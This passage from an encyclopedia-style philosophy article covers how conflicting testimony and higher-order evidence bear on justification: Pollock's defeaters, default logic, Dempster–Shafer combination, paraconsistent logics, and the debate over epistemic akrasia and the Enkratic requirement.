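
Appearances can also be inconsistent without anyone noticing. It seems obvious to many people that for every condition there is a set containing exactly the things that meet it. Bertrand Russell showed that there is no set of exactly the things that are not members of themselves, because such a set would be a member of itself if and only if it was not. A person who has never heard of this argument may have no defeater, so phenomenal conservatism seems to imply that she is justified in believing something that could not be true. Neither the threshold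 view nor the normic support view allows that, because a contradiction has a probability of 0 and is true in no possible situation. The drawback of both views is that whether someone's evidence supports a belief can depend on logical facts that she has no idea how to prove.

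## Settling contradictory reports by rules of defeat and combination

When two reports contradict each other, it is natural to say that they cancel out or that one defeats the other. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to turn this idea into exact procedures for determining what a person may conclude from the conflicting evidence.

### Two kinds of defeater

John Pollock worked on a theory of defeat for twenty-five years and implemented it in a computer program, OSCAR. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) calls a reason conclusive if it logically entails its conclusion, and prima facie if it only creates a presumption in favour of it. Testimony and perception provide prima facie reasons, which further information can defeat in two ways.

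A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. Ben's report that the light was not red rebuts Anna's report that it was. An undercutting defeater breaks the connection between the reason and the conclusion. In Pollock's example, something looks red, but you learn that it is lit by red lamps, which can make things look red when they aren't. This is no reason to think that it isn't red, but you can no longer rely on how it looks. If the juror discovers that Ben was watching a different junction, that undercuts his report without showing whether the light was red. Ben's report no longer rebuts Anna's, and the juror may believe her again.

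Defeat can also be partial. In *Undercutting Defeat*, McGrath counts a loss of some support as defeat, whereas Pollock's 1994 rules only determine whether a conclusion survives. Scott Sturgeon argues that undercutters defeat a belief only in combination with a further belief about what the first is based on. In *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018), Casullo defends Pollock's account.

### Equally good arguments

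Pollock breaks arguments into steps. Roughly, a step survives if the steps it rests on survive and none of its defeaters does. This rule alone doesn't settle the traffic light case, because Anna's argument survives if Ben's fails, and vice versa. Pollock therefore adds a principle of collective defeat. If every argument in a group has a defeater within the group, and none has a surviving defeater outside it, they all fail. Anna's and Ben's arguments both fail under this principle, so the juror should believe neither witness.

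In Pollock's example, Smith says that it is raining and Jones, who is equally reliable, says that it is sunny. Pollock says nobody would think you rational if you chose to believe Smith while admitting that you had no better reason to believe him than Jones. Some computer scientists replied that a person who has to act is better off choosing than doing nothing. Pollock agrees when the choice is between two equally good picnic sites. But if a doctor's evidence is evenly split between two diseases, and treating the wrong one would do great harm, it may be better to treat neither. A doctor who had already picked a diagnosis at random would no longer see any reason to hold back. Pollock concludes that people should first record that the evidence is tied and then decide what to do.

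A conflict between two reports can also threaten unrelated claims. Suppose a third witness, Clara, says that the van was white. Anna's claim that the light was red implies that either the light was red or the van was not white. Together with Ben's claim that the light was not red, this implies that the van was not white. The same reasoning produces an argument against any claim. Pollock prevents this by considering every consistent way of deciding which arguments survive. A conclusion is justified only if it survives in all of them. Here, either Anna's argument survives and Ben's fails, or the reverse. The argument against Clara's claim needs both, so it never survives, and Clara's argument always does.

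Sometimes there is no consistent way to decide which reports to accept. Suppose Jones says that Smith is unreliable, Smith says that Robertson is unreliable, and Robertson says that Jones is unreliable. If we accept what Jones says, we have to dismiss what Smith says about Robertson. But then we have to accept what Robertson says, and so dismiss what Jones says after all. Pollock leaves the status of such reports undecided, so none of the three accusations is justified. If Smith is the only one who said that it is raining, that claim isn't justified either.

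### Collective defeat in the lottery and the preface

In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, one ticket must win, so the arguments that each ticket other than ticket 7 will lose combine into an argument that ticket 7 will win. The same holds for every ticket. By collective defeat, the ticket-holder is therefore not justified in believing of any ticket that it will lose. Pollock supports this verdict by arguing that if you were justified in believing that a ticket would lose, it would be irrational to buy it however large the prize, yet a one-in-a-million chance of a billion dollars is plainly worth a dollar. But the same reasoning would rule out ordinary justified beliefs. A juror who had heard only Anna could justifiably believe that the light was red, even though she would be foolish to stake her house on it to win a dollar.

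Pollock wants the opposite verdict on the preface paradox. He points out that if colour vision is at most 99.9% reliable, then out of 10,000 colour judgements at least one is almost certainly wrong. If that were enough for collective defeat, nobody would be justified in any belief about what colour something is.

His solution depends on how the argument against each claim works. To argue that the historian's 300th claim is false, one has to assume that her book contains a mistake and that her other 299 claims are true. But if those 299 are true, the probability that the book contains a mistake drops from about 0.95 to 0.01. One premise undercuts the reason for the other, so the argument defeats itself. This doesn't happen in the lottery, because assuming that 999 tickets lose doesn't weaken the reason for thinking that one of the 1,000 wins.

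The historian therefore keeps all 300 beliefs, but Pollock also holds that whatever follows deductively from undefeated conclusions is undefeated. She is then justified in believing that her book contains no mistakes, an awkward result that Smith accepts. Pollock's solution also does not help her if an omniscient referee tells her that exactly one claim is false. The referee's testimony is just as reliable if the other 299 claims are true, so nothing undercuts it, and equally good arguments for the 300 claims are all defeated together. Smith's theory of normality has the same result when the claims are equally well supported.

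### The Nixon diamond

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, represents prima facie reasons as rules of the form "if *A*, and it is consistent to suppose *B*, conclude *B*". The standard example of a conflict is the Nixon diamond, which Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, sets out as follows:

- **Facts:** Nixon is a Quaker, and Nixon is a Republican.
- **Quaker rule:** if Nixon is a Quaker, and it is consistent to suppose that he is a pacifist, conclude that he is.
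- **Republican rule:** if Nixon is a Republican, and it is consistent to suppose that he is not a pacifist, conclude that he is not.

If we apply the Quaker rule first, we conclude that Nixon is a pacifist. That blocks the Republican rule, because its conclusion would now be inconsistent with what we have accepted. Applying the Republican rule first blocks the Quaker rule. This gives two consistent sets of conclusions, called extensions. Horty discusses three ways of using them. The first two are called credulous and the third sceptical.

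| Policy | What to conclude about Nixon | What this implies about justification |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one extension | That he is a pacifist, or that he isn't, depending on the choice | Either belief is permitted, but not both together |
| Accept whatever is in at least one extension | That he is a pacifist, and that he isn't, but not the conjunction | Contradictory beliefs can each be justified, and conjunction closure fails |
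| Accept only what is in every extension | Nothing about whether he is a pacifist | Neither belief is justified |

Horty says that people often pick an extension and that this can be sensible, but an arbitrary choice doesn't determine what follows from the information. Pollock thinks credulous reasoners are wrong, for the reason he gives about Smith and Jones.

The second policy looks more reasonable if we read its conclusions as "there is good reason to believe that Nixon is a pacifist" and "there is good reason to believe that he is not", which can both be true. But, as Horty observes, they don't settle whether we should believe that he is a pacifist. In evidentialist terms, they describe some of the evidence but not what the total evidence supports. The sceptical policy does settle this, and it gives the same result as collective defeat.

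In this simple form, default logic ignores how many witnesses support each side. If two more independent witnesses back Anna, there is still one extension in which the light was red and another in which it was not. A sceptic therefore still suspends judgement, although the probability that the light was red is now about 0.99. The rules need priorities or weights to avoid this. Knoks uses a related logic for conflicts between requirements on belief, rather than between reports.

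### Agreement between witnesses who contradict each other

Conflicting reports may share a consequence. In Horty's example, a man's dying parents have half a million dollars each, and he wants to put a large deposit on a yacht that he can afford only if he inherits from at least one of them. His brother writes that the man will inherit their mother's money and the brother will inherit their father's. His sister writes that the man will inherit their father's money and she will inherit their mother's. Both siblings are extremely reliable. Their letters contradict each other, but on either account the man inherits half a million dollars.

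That conclusion is in both extensions, so it follows under the sceptical policy. Horty thinks the man may reasonably refuse to believe it, and reports that most people he has asked are suspicious of it too. Each letter undermines the other, so the man has no unopposed reason to expect any money. A stricter sceptic would accept a conclusion only if the same argument for it appears in every extension. The man could then conclude only that his siblings wrote what they did.

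The stricter policy looks too cautious in at least some versions of the case. Suppose the four combinations of inheriting or not inheriting from each parent are equally likely at first. Each sibling is independently right 90% of the time, and otherwise is equally likely to report any of the three wrong combinations. After his brother's letter, the probability that he inherits something is about 0.97. His sister's contradictory letter raises it to about 0.98. The letters would lower his confidence only if the siblings' mistakes were related in a particular way. They might be, if each sibling knows his or her own inheritance but is guessing about the rest. In that case, the recipient of the letters might well inherit nothing.

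Horty's other examples also suggest that the answer depends on the subject matter. Suppose people tend to live where they work and where their spouses live. If Mary works in Vancouver and her husband lives in Toronto, she probably lives in one of those cities. If Carol works in College Park, Maryland, and her husband works in Alexandria, Virginia, they may well live together in Washington, which is near both. In each case, every extension places the wife in one of the two cities mentioned, so a rule that relies only on the extensions can't treat the cases differently.

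### Belief functions

Dempster–Shafer theory gives reports numerical weights but can leave some of the weight uncommitted between a claim and its denial. *Probability judgement* (Shafer 2016) gives an example in which Shafer's friend Betty, who has a 0.9 probability of being reliable, says that a limb has fallen on his car. If she is reliable, the limb fell, but if she isn't, it may still have fallen, so her report gives him no reason to believe that it didn't. His degree of belief should be 0.9 that the limb fell and 0 that it didn't, with the remaining 0.1 uncommitted. If Sally, who is equally likely to be reliable, independently agrees, the probability that at least one of them is reliable is 0.99, and that becomes his degree of belief that the limb fell.

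When two witnesses contradict each other, they can't both be reliable. Applied to Anna and Ben, with a weight of 0.9 each, the possibilities are:

| | Anna is reliable (0.9) | Anna is unreliable (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben is reliable (0.9)** | Impossible: 0.81 | Not red: 0.09 |
| **Ben is unreliable (0.1)** | Red: 0.09 | Undecided: 0.01 |

The conflict is 0.81. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other figures by the remaining 0.19 so that they add up to 1. The juror then believes to degree 9/19, or about 0.47, that the light was red, and to the same degree that it was not. About 0.05 stays undecided.

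The degree of belief in a claim is the total weight on possibilities that imply it. Pearl, in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, defines a claim's plausibility as 1 minus the degree of belief in its negation. For "the light was red", the degree of belief is 0.47 and the plausibility is 0.53. Because no weight counts toward both a claim and its negation, their degrees of belief never add up to more than 1. If we accept only claims whose degree of belief exceeds a threshold of one half or more, we therefore never accept both. We can still arrive at the inconsistent beliefs of the lottery paradox, because ordinary probabilities are a special case of belief functions.

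Belief functions distinguish the juror who has heard both witnesses from one who has heard neither. The juror who has heard neither has a degree of belief of 0 on each side and leaves everything undecided, whereas a Bayesian calculation might give both jurors a probability of 0.5. However, the rescaled degrees of belief don't show how serious the conflict was. If each witness had a weight of only 0.5, a third of the total would stay undecided, but with weights of 0.99, only about 0.005 would. So the more trustworthy the two witnesses are, the closer the first juror's degrees of belief come to those of someone who knows that a coin is fair, even though she has just heard two excellent sources contradict each other.

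*The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence* reports that, in a study of legal evidence, most participants continued to support the suspects implicated by conflicting evidence, but a minority withdrew some of their support and became more undecided.

The rule also requires independent sources. If Betty and Sally both say they heard a burglar, a dog might have misled them both. Shafer would treat whether a dog was there as a separate question with its own evidence, and only then combine the reports. Wilson's *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013) raises a subtler problem with Dempster's original justification, which treats the sources as independent and then removes the impossible combinations. Someone who already knows that certain combinations are impossible shouldn't have treated the sources as independent. This objection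 can be answered for Anna and Ben, because the juror can judge their reliability to be independent before she hears what they say. Wilson derives the rule from other assumptions, partly to cover cases where that answer isn't available.

### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. Suppose one doctor gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour, while another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis on which they can both be right, and it gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and rescales 0.0001 to 1. The combined probability of a brain tumour is therefore 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

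In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) call the validity of rescaling "open to question" and restrict when sources can be combined. They imagine a table with a row for each case and a column for each source. Two sources are combinable only if a single table could match both sets of figures without a contradiction in any row. The doctors fail this test because one doctor's column would have meningitis in 99% of the rows, and the other's never allows it. Anna and Ben also fail, because if "red" fills 90% of one column and "not red" fills 90% of the other, the columns contradict each other in at least 80% of the rows. The test seems too strict, because Anna's 0.9 is her reliability in general, not her reliability in cases where Ben contradicts her.

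A better explanation is that the figures leave no room for either doctor to be wrong. The first gives concussion a probability of 0, and the second gives meningitis 0. If both are right to rule those out, a tumour is the only possibility left. Suppose instead that each doctor, like each witness, has only a 0.9 chance of being reliable. We then multiply their figures by 0.9 and leave 0.1 undecided before combining them. Dempster's rule now gives meningitis and concussion about 0.47 each and a tumour about 0.01, with 0.05 undecided. This is nearly the same as the result for Anna and Ben, and it seems sensible.

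*Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for a statistics package, also gets a realistic result from Dempster's rule by modelling the case differently. Its result matches that of the disjunctive rule, which assumes only that at least one source is right and puts about 0.98 on "meningitis or concussion" without favouring either. Zadeh's case therefore shows that Dempster's rule can't detect when its inputs overstate a source's reliability, not that the rule is useless. When nearly all the weight is conflict, we should recheck the inputs before we believe the answer.

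### Logics that tolerate contradictory evidence

In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If a computer stores both Anna's report and Ben's as facts, it can infer both that the van was stolen and that it wasn't. In the 1970s, Nuel Belnap and J. Michael Dunn developed a logic that avoids this. It separately records whether the computer has been told that a claim is true and whether it has been told that it is false, which gives four possible values: true only, false only, both and neither. "The light was red" has the value both. If nobody has mentioned a theft, "the van was stolen" has the value neither.

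A conjunction counts as told true if both its parts do, and an "or" statement does if at least one part does. This blocks the argument that threatened Clara's report. "The light was red or the van was not white" counts as told true because Anna said the light was red, and "The light was not red" counts as told true because Ben said so. But nobody has said that the van was not white, so that claim does not count as told true. The logic rejects the inference from "*A* or *B*" and "not *A*" to *B*, because *A* may have the value "both".

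Walter Carnielli and Abilio Rodrigues explicitly interpret this kind of logic in epistemic terms. Inferences in their systems preserve evidence rather than truth, and a person can have evidence for a claim, against it, both or neither. They also introduce a symbol that marks a claim as settled, which restores classical logic for that claim. For example, if a traffic camera settles the colour of the light and the juror still keeps evidence on both sides, every claim follows. She has to discard one of the reports, but the logic doesn't determine when a claim is settled or which report to discard.

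These logics seem to model which reports have been made rather than what the reports support. When two more witnesses back Anna, "the light was red" still has Belnap and Dunn's value "both", although the balance of the evidence has changed substantially. The value also stays the same when the juror learns that Ben was watching a different junction, because Ben still made his report. The value can be misleading even as a record of what people said. Since "red" and "not red" both count as told true, so does "the light was red and not red", which neither witness said. If we took this value to mean support from the total evidence, evidentialism would imply that the juror is justified in believing a contradiction.

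## Allowing for evidence about what the evidence supports

Suppose the juror in the traffic case learns that a fever has been making her misjudge witnesses all week. She has learned nothing about the light. Anna's and Ben's reports have not changed, and neither has what they support, but she now has a reason to doubt the conclusion she drew from them. Evidence about what one's evidence supports, or about how well one is judging that evidence, is called higher-order evidence.

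Such evidence creates conflicts because of what Smithies calls meta-coherence, the requirement that one's attitudes agree with one's beliefs about which attitudes one ought to have. This is also called the Enkratic requirement, and violating it is called epistemic akrasia. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio describe two forms of akrasia in *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia*. A person can believe a claim while believing that rationality forbids her to believe it, or fail to believe a claim while believing that rationality requires her to believe it.

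### Mabel, the drug and the pilot

In Worsnip's example, Miss Marple tells Mabel that the clues support the vicar's guilt, when in fact they point to nobody. If Mabel follows her evidence as Worsnip reads it, she has to admit that she ought to believe the vicar is guilty and that she doesn't.

Mabel has seen the same clues as Miss Marple, and Worsnip's reading requires that Miss Marple's opinion of them add nothing to the case against the vicar. One might object that an expert's verdict is itself evidence against him. It would be if Mabel had waited outside, since Miss Marple would be unlikely to accuse him without having found something. If her opinion also adds something when Mabel has seen the clues, perhaps because Miss Marple may have noticed a connection that Mabel missed, then Mabel's total evidence may support the vicar's guilt, and the conflict disappears.

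*The Unity of Evidence and Coherence* quotes a case from Christensen (2007) that is harder to explain away. A logician proves a theorem after having coffee with a friend, and checks the proof several times. A trusted colleague then tells him that the friend has been slipping people a drug that makes 99% of them prone to errors in reasoning. The only symptom they notice is unusually sweaty palms, and the logician's palms are sweating. It seems he should become less confident of the theorem. But the theorem is a logical truth, so the laws of probability require him to be certain of it. If he stays certain while doubting the reasoning that led him there, he is akratic.

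In an example from Adam Elga, a pilot correctly works out that she has enough fuel for a scenic detour. She then gets misleading evidence that she has hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair reasoning without the sufferer noticing. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* retells a version in which a pilot must work out whether she can reach Hawaii, and hypoxic pilots reach the correct conclusion only 50% of the time. A pilot who judged herself by that record would be only about 50% confident in her answer.

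| Person | What the original evidence supports | What the higher-order evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Mabel | Suspending judgement about the vicar | Believing that her evidence supports his guilt |
| The logician | Being certain of the theorem | Doubting that his reasoning justifies such certainty |
| The pilot | Believing that there is enough fuel | Doubting that she is entitled to believe it |

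The danger of a crash makes the pilot's case look clearer than it is. She should skip the detour even if there is only a small chance that she has miscalculated, so the fact that taking it would be reckless doesn't show that she should stop believing she has enough fuel. Still, if half of such calculations are wrong, it would be strange for her to be as confident as before.

Neither of Pollock's kinds of defeater quite explains why. Signs of hypoxia are no reason to think that the fuel will run out, so they don't rebut her conclusion. They also differ from the red lamps that undercut the appearance of a red object, because the distance and the gauge reading remain just as good a guide to whether she has enough fuel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* explains that some philosophers see a conflict here between the attitude that seems rational and the attitude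 that the evidence supports. Others see a conflict within the person's own beliefs if she stays confident while judging that her confidence is probably irrational.

### The unmarked clock

In *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality*, Schwarz distinguishes doubts about whether one has responded properly to one's evidence from imperfect information about what that evidence is. The logician and the pilot have doubts about their reasoning. But even a person who reasons perfectly can face a conflict if she isn't sure what her evidence is. Williamson devised cases of this kind, and Sophie Horowitz adapted them to the debate over akrasia.

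Imagine that a woman glances across a room at an unmarked clock with a single hand that moves in one-minute steps. The hand is at 20, and her evidence leaves 19, 20 and 21 equally likely. If the hand had been at 19 or 21, her evidence would have centred on that position instead.

| Position of the hand | Positions that her evidence leaves open | Probability of "it is at 19 or 21" |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18, 19, 20 | 1/3 |
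| 20 | 19, 20, 21 | 2/3 |
| 21 | 20, 21, 22 | 1/3 |

Because the hand is at 20, her evidence gives the claim that it is at 19 or 21 a probability of 2/3. If the hand were at either of those positions, her evidence would give the claim a probability of only 1/3. So it is 2/3 likely, on her evidence, that her evidence gives the claim a probability of only 1/3. If a probability above 0.6 is enough for belief, her evidence supports believing that the hand is at 19 or 21. It also supports believing that her evidence does not support this.

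A threshold of 0.7 would block the result for one clock, but not in general. Suppose she looks at ten such clocks, all with their hands at 20. Her evidence leaves 21 equally likely possibilities: every hand is at 20, or exactly one of the ten is a minute ahead or a minute behind. As before, if the hands had been in different positions, her evidence would have centred on those. The claim that exactly one hand is off from 20, and by one minute, has a probability of 20/21. But if that claim is true, her evidence centres on an arrangement with one hand off. Of the 21 possibilities it then leaves open, only that arrangement makes the claim true. In the others, the same hand is back at 20 or two minutes away from it, or a second hand is also off. So there is a 20/21 probability that her evidence gives the claim a probability of only 1/21.

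These beliefs fit together, though they look strange. If the evidence about the single clock gives "19 or 21" a probability of 1/3, then the hand must be at 19 or 21. So if the woman learned that she ought to be less confident of the claim, she should become certain of it. This violates Rational Reflection, a principle that Christensen, in *Epistemic Akrasia*, traces to his own earlier work. Under this principle, one's credence in a claim should be *x* on the supposition that the ideally rational credence in it is *x*.

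Elga proposed a weaker principle that the clock does not violate. Let Cr be a person's credences and Pr any set of credences that might be the ideally rational one in her situation. Then

Cr(*p* | Pr is ideal) = Pr(*p* | Pr is ideal).

Suppose the ideal credences are those that fit a hand at 19. The woman can infer from this that the hand is at 19, so her credence in "19 or 21" on that supposition is 1. The credences that fit a hand at 19 normally give the claim only 1/3. But conditional on their being ideal, they also place the hand at 19 and give the claim a credence of 1, which matches hers.

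Kevin Dorst proposed a different principle, Simple Trust. On the supposition that the ideal credence in a claim is at least *x*, one's own credence in it should be at least *x*. The clock case violates this principle. The ideal credence in "19 or 21" is at least 2/3 only if the hand is at 20, and in that case the claim is false. So on the supposition that the ideal credence is at least 2/3, the woman's credence should be 0. Anyone who accepts Simple Trust must therefore reject this description of her evidence.

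Williamson used such cases to argue that people can know things that, on their evidence, they probably don't know. The woman's evidence makes it certain that the hand is at 19, 20 or 21. But given that evidence, the probability is 2/3 that her evidence leaves open a position outside that range, in which case she wouldn't know that the hand is within it.

### When akrasia seems rational

Worsnip concludes from Mabel's case that respecting the evidence and being coherent can conflict (though he thinks the two requirements involve different senses of "ought"). Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson instead reject the coherence requirement. Grajner and Schmidt, in *Defending the Enkratic Requirement*, quote a passage in which Lasonen-Aarnio says that following a correct inductive policy can be rational even for someone with evidence that she has made a rational error in doing so. On this view,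 the pilot may keep believing that she has enough fuel.

Lasonen-Aarnio adds that the pilot would still be doing something wrong. People who ignore their own judgement that a belief is irrational will usually do so whether the judgement is true or false. An akratic belief may therefore fit the evidence and still come from a bad disposition. This explanation has the advantage of not treating the widespread dislike of akrasia as a simple mistake. But it implies that the pilot's bad disposition happens to give her the right belief, and many people would say she shouldn't have that belief at all.

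Christensen agrees with them about cases like the pilot's. He defends akrasia more selectively in his 2024 paper. His example of irrational akrasia is Anya, a medical resident who has worked out a drug dosage. She learns that she has been awake for thirty hours, and she knows she often miscalculates dosages when tired. It would be irrational for her to stay confident in the dosage while admitting that her confidence is probably irrational. But he thinks akrasia is rational for two other people.

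Chitra is an undergraduate whose professors, experts on rationality, teach that only deductive reasoning can make a belief rational. They say that beliefs based on past experience are generally accurate but not rational. They have a confident answer to every objection that Chitra and her classmates raise, and she has no idea how controversial the theory is, so she believes it on their authority. At lunch she is confident that her sandwich will nourish her, as earlier sandwiches have, and also confident that this belief is irrational. Christensen thinks that no other combination of beliefs would be a better response to her evidence.

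Berto knows that a certain drug makes people judge nearly all valid arguments of a particular kind invalid, and vice versa. He has seen videos of himself doing this. He takes a placebo that he reasonably thinks is the drug, then looks at a valid argument. It looks valid to him, so he concludes that it is almost certainly invalid. He also accepts a theory that anyone with his evidence about the drug should judge an invalid argument valid, since a rational person would see that it was invalid and then reverse that verdict. Because he thinks this argument is invalid, he infers that he ought to believe it is valid. So he believes both that the argument is invalid and that this belief is irrational.

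Anya's case differs from these because her evidence of irrationality is also evidence that she got the dosage wrong. Chitra's professors gave her no reason to expect the sandwich to poison her, and Berto thinks the rational belief about the argument would be false. This suggests asking of higher-order evidence whether a belief that is irrational in the way the evidence indicates is also more likely to be false. The answer is yes for the logician and the pilot, but no for the woman looking at the clock.

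Dorst objects that someone like Berto will expect rational bets to lose money. Berto thinks it would be rational to bet that the argument is valid, but also thinks he would lose. Christensen replies that this confuses the bets that are rational with the bets Berto believes are rational. The rational bet for him is that the argument is invalid, and he expects to win it. Berto also has good reason to look at the argument before betting, as long as he then bets against his first impression.

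A critic might say instead that Chitra's professors use the word "rational" to mean something else. If the professors agree that past experience makes it very likely that the sandwich is nourishing, an evidentialist may think they have conceded everything that matters. Christensen argues that their theory can be about rationality even if it is mistaken, just as a mistaken view about morality can still be about morality. He also points out that reputable philosophers defend theories on which a belief's rationality depends partly on factors unrelated to its accuracy. Elga's principle allows Berto's beliefs but not Chitra's, and Simple Trust rules out the beliefs of both. Christensen takes this as a reason to reject the two principles.

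Christensen (2026) has changed his account of why akrasia can be rational. *Thoroughly Modest Believing* considers modest theories of rationality, on which people should lower their confidence when they have evidence that their thinking may be faulty. Such a theory can undermine itself, for example if people have reason to doubt the thinking that led them to accept it. Some philosophers have suggested that a person can then lose confidence in the theory while still forming beliefs in accordance with it, which is akratic. Christensen argues that this can be rational, but that a defence of akrasia based on the person's views about accuracy cannot succeed and is not needed. If he is right, the question about accuracy still separates Anya from Chitra, but it cannot be the deeper reason why akrasia is sometimes rational.

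### Rational mistakes about rationality

Anyone who is rationally akratic must have made a rational mistake about rationality. If Chitra's belief about the sandwich is rational, her belief that it is irrational is false. Michael Titelbaum denies that such mistakes can be rational. His fixed-point thesis is that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality". On his view, evidence can rationally mislead us about murders and sandwiches, but not about what rationality requires.

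Titelbaum argues for the thesis on the grounds that akrasia is irrational. Roughly, suppose that rationality requires someone to believe a claim, but she thinks that rationality forbids her to believe it. She is irrational either way, because she is akratic if she believes the claim and violates the requirement if she doesn't. So no fully rational response to her situation can include her mistake about what rationality forbids.

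That argument does not show that the mistake itself is at fault. Her evidence might require her to make it, so that she would violate some requirement whatever she believed. To exclude this, one has to assume that the requirements of rationality never conflict in this way. In *Dilemmism and the Fixed Point Thesis*, Hughes (2018) asked how arguments for the thesis fare if epistemic dilemmas are possible. His chapter "Against the Fixed-Point Thesis" appears in Schmidt and Grajner's 2026 volume, where Andy Mueller also asks whether higher-order evidence gives us any reason to believe in dilemmas.

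Titelbaum also explains why the mistakes would be irrational. People can work out what rationality requires just by thinking, and he holds that no observation can defeat the justification this gives them. Christensen objects that nobody can establish just by thinking whether their own mind is working properly. Even a perfect reasoner could receive misleading evidence that someone had drugged her, and she would then have reason to trust her conclusions less, whether they were about murder, logic or rationality.

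Littlejohn offers another explanation, that a person who misjudges what she ought to believe shows the same incompetence as one who believes the wrong thing. This fits a conspiracy theorist who thinks his theory is reasonable, but not Chitra. She would have to ignore overwhelming experience to doubt her sandwich, whereas she only had to trust her teachers to accept their theory.

*It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) starts from the platitude that a rational belief on any subject can be false. This is hard to combine with the Enkratic requirement, and *Giving Up the Enkratic Principle* illustrates the difficulty with an example that involves no drugs or tiredness. Suppose rationality in fact requires people to stand firm when someone equally well placed to judge disagrees with them. You have written a doctoral thesis on the question and, after carefully weighing the arguments, concluded that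 rationality requires compromise. You are 80% confident of some political claim, and your equally well-informed partner disagrees. Rationality requires you to stay at 80%, but your evidence supports believing that you ought to lower your confidence.

The paper's solution is to stop treating coherence as a requirement. Someone whose attitudes agree with her views about what she ought to believe is usually doing her best, so coherence is a sign, though not a guarantee, that she deserves no blame. If you compromise with your partner, you violate a requirement of rationality but may be blameless. Feldman and Conee make a similar distinction when they say that a paranoid man's belief is unjustified even though he can't help it. This solution is less satisfying in the pilot's case. If her total evidence still supports believing that she has enough fuel, she violates no requirement by staying confident,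 and the worst we can say is that she may deserve blame.

### Evidence that is certain about itself

Smithies accepts the Enkratic requirement and denies that evidence can ever conflict with it. On his view, if a claim has a certain probability on a person's evidence, then it is also certain on her evidence that the claim has that probability. *The Unity of Evidence and Coherence* derives this from two assumptions:

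- **Evidence is self-evident.** If a person has total evidence *E*, it is certain on her evidence that she has *E*.
- **Facts about support are like logical truths.** If *E* gives *p* a probability of *n*, it is certain on any evidence that *E* gives *p* that probability.

So if the evidence gives *p* a probability of 0.7, it also makes it certain that *p*'s probability is 0.7. A person whose credences match her evidence will never think that they don't. Smithies finds weaker principles inadequate. Elga's principle, for instance, allows someone to be certain that her credence is irrational as long as she has no idea whether it should be higher or lower.

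A surprising consequence is that Mabel's evidence makes it certain that the clues do not support the vicar's guilt, whatever Miss Marple says. Likewise, a logician's evidence makes a theorem certain even if an expert tells him it is false. Smithies accepts that this sounds wrong, and explains why it does by distinguishing two standards.

Suppose Holmes and Watson have the same complicated evidence, which in fact points to the butler. Holmes can see this but keeps it to himself. Watson can't, and knows he is bad at such cases. By the ideal standard, Watson should believe that the butler did it, because that is what the evidence supports. By a non-ideal standard, he should suspend judgement, both about the butler and about what the evidence supports. Matching one's beliefs to one's evidence is always the best rule to follow, but it may not be the best rule to *try* to follow. A person who knows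 she is likely to fail may get closer to what her evidence supports by being cautious. According to Smithies, the pilot's higher-order evidence changes which policy she should adopt, but not how probable it is that she has enough fuel.

Smithies uses people's dispositions in a similar way to explain why coherence seems valuable. Three detectives have evidence that is neutral between murder and suicide. Amy suspends judgement, Beth believes it was murder, and Carl believes both that it was murder and that it was suicide, although he knows it can't have been both. Only Amy respects the evidence, but Beth seems to be doing better than Carl. Smithies suggests this is because Beth would probably get easier cases right, whereas Carl would not. Smithies says Beth's consistency would be worth nothing if it were a coincidence.

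The clock case directly tests the assumption that evidence is self-evident. In the model, the woman has different evidence for each position of the hand. If her evidence made it certain what her evidence was, she could work out that the hand was at 20. But in the model her evidence leaves 19 and 21 open, so Smithies has to reject the model.

He can describe the case differently, because he takes a person's evidence to consist of how things seem to her. Suppose the hand looks a certain way to the woman. It is equally likely to look that way at 19, 20 or 21, and never looks that way at any other position. If all positions were equally likely initially, the probability of "19 or 21" is again 2/3. But this time she is certain how the hand looks to her, so she is also certain that the probability is 2/3, and there is no akrasia.

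This only works if the way things look to her can't create the same problem as the position of the hand. Someone who can't tell 20 from 21 may also be unable to tell apart two very slightly different appearances. If the appearances she can rule out depend on which one she has, we can number the appearances and repeat the calculation. Smithies would reply that appearances differ from clock hands because her evidence about how things seem to her is simply how they seem, so although she can misjudge how they seem, her evidence can't mislead her about it. The reply is consistent, but it requires her evidence to distinguish between appearances that she may be unable to tell apart.

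The conflict may also reappear at the non-ideal level. If the woman allows for her limited ability to tell appearances apart, her best available policy may be to have a credence of 2/3 in the claim while thinking that her evidence probably supports a lower credence. Smithies already grants that non-ideal rationality can require people to be uncertain or mistaken about their evidence, so he has no obvious way to rule this out.

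Christensen objects to the ideal standard itself. Even someone who reasons perfectly can't be certain that her mind is working properly, and he doesn't see how it could be ideal for her to be confident of a conclusion while thinking that her reasoning for it was probably unreliable. The standard is also of little practical help, since the pilot wants to know how confident to be given that she may have made a mistake. Smithies's answer is that she should depart from what her evidence supports. If "justified" describes what she should believe in that sense, then what she is justified in believing differs from what her evidence supports.

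### Does an akratic person contradict herself?

Defenders of the Enkratic requirement often point out that it sounds odd to say "the vicar is guilty, but my evidence doesn't support believing it". Yet both halves can be true. Grajner and Schmidt admit that this oddity, or the difficulty of understanding someone who is openly akratic, may not show that people *ought* to avoid akrasia, so they try to find an actual contradiction.

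In one of their examples, Bianca is abseiling down a mountain and believes, after several checks, that she prepared the rope safely. Her companion then tells her that she is showing signs of hypoxia, and she comes to believe that her evidence may well not support her belief. Suppose she reaches the firmer conclusion that it doesn't support it, but keeps the belief. Grajner and Schmidt's argument has three steps:

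1. To believe something justifiably, a person must believe it because she appreciates how her evidence supports it.
2. Someone who appreciates this also believes, at least in the background, that her evidence supports the claim.
3. So if she also believes that her evidence does not support the claim, she has contradictory beliefs about her evidence.

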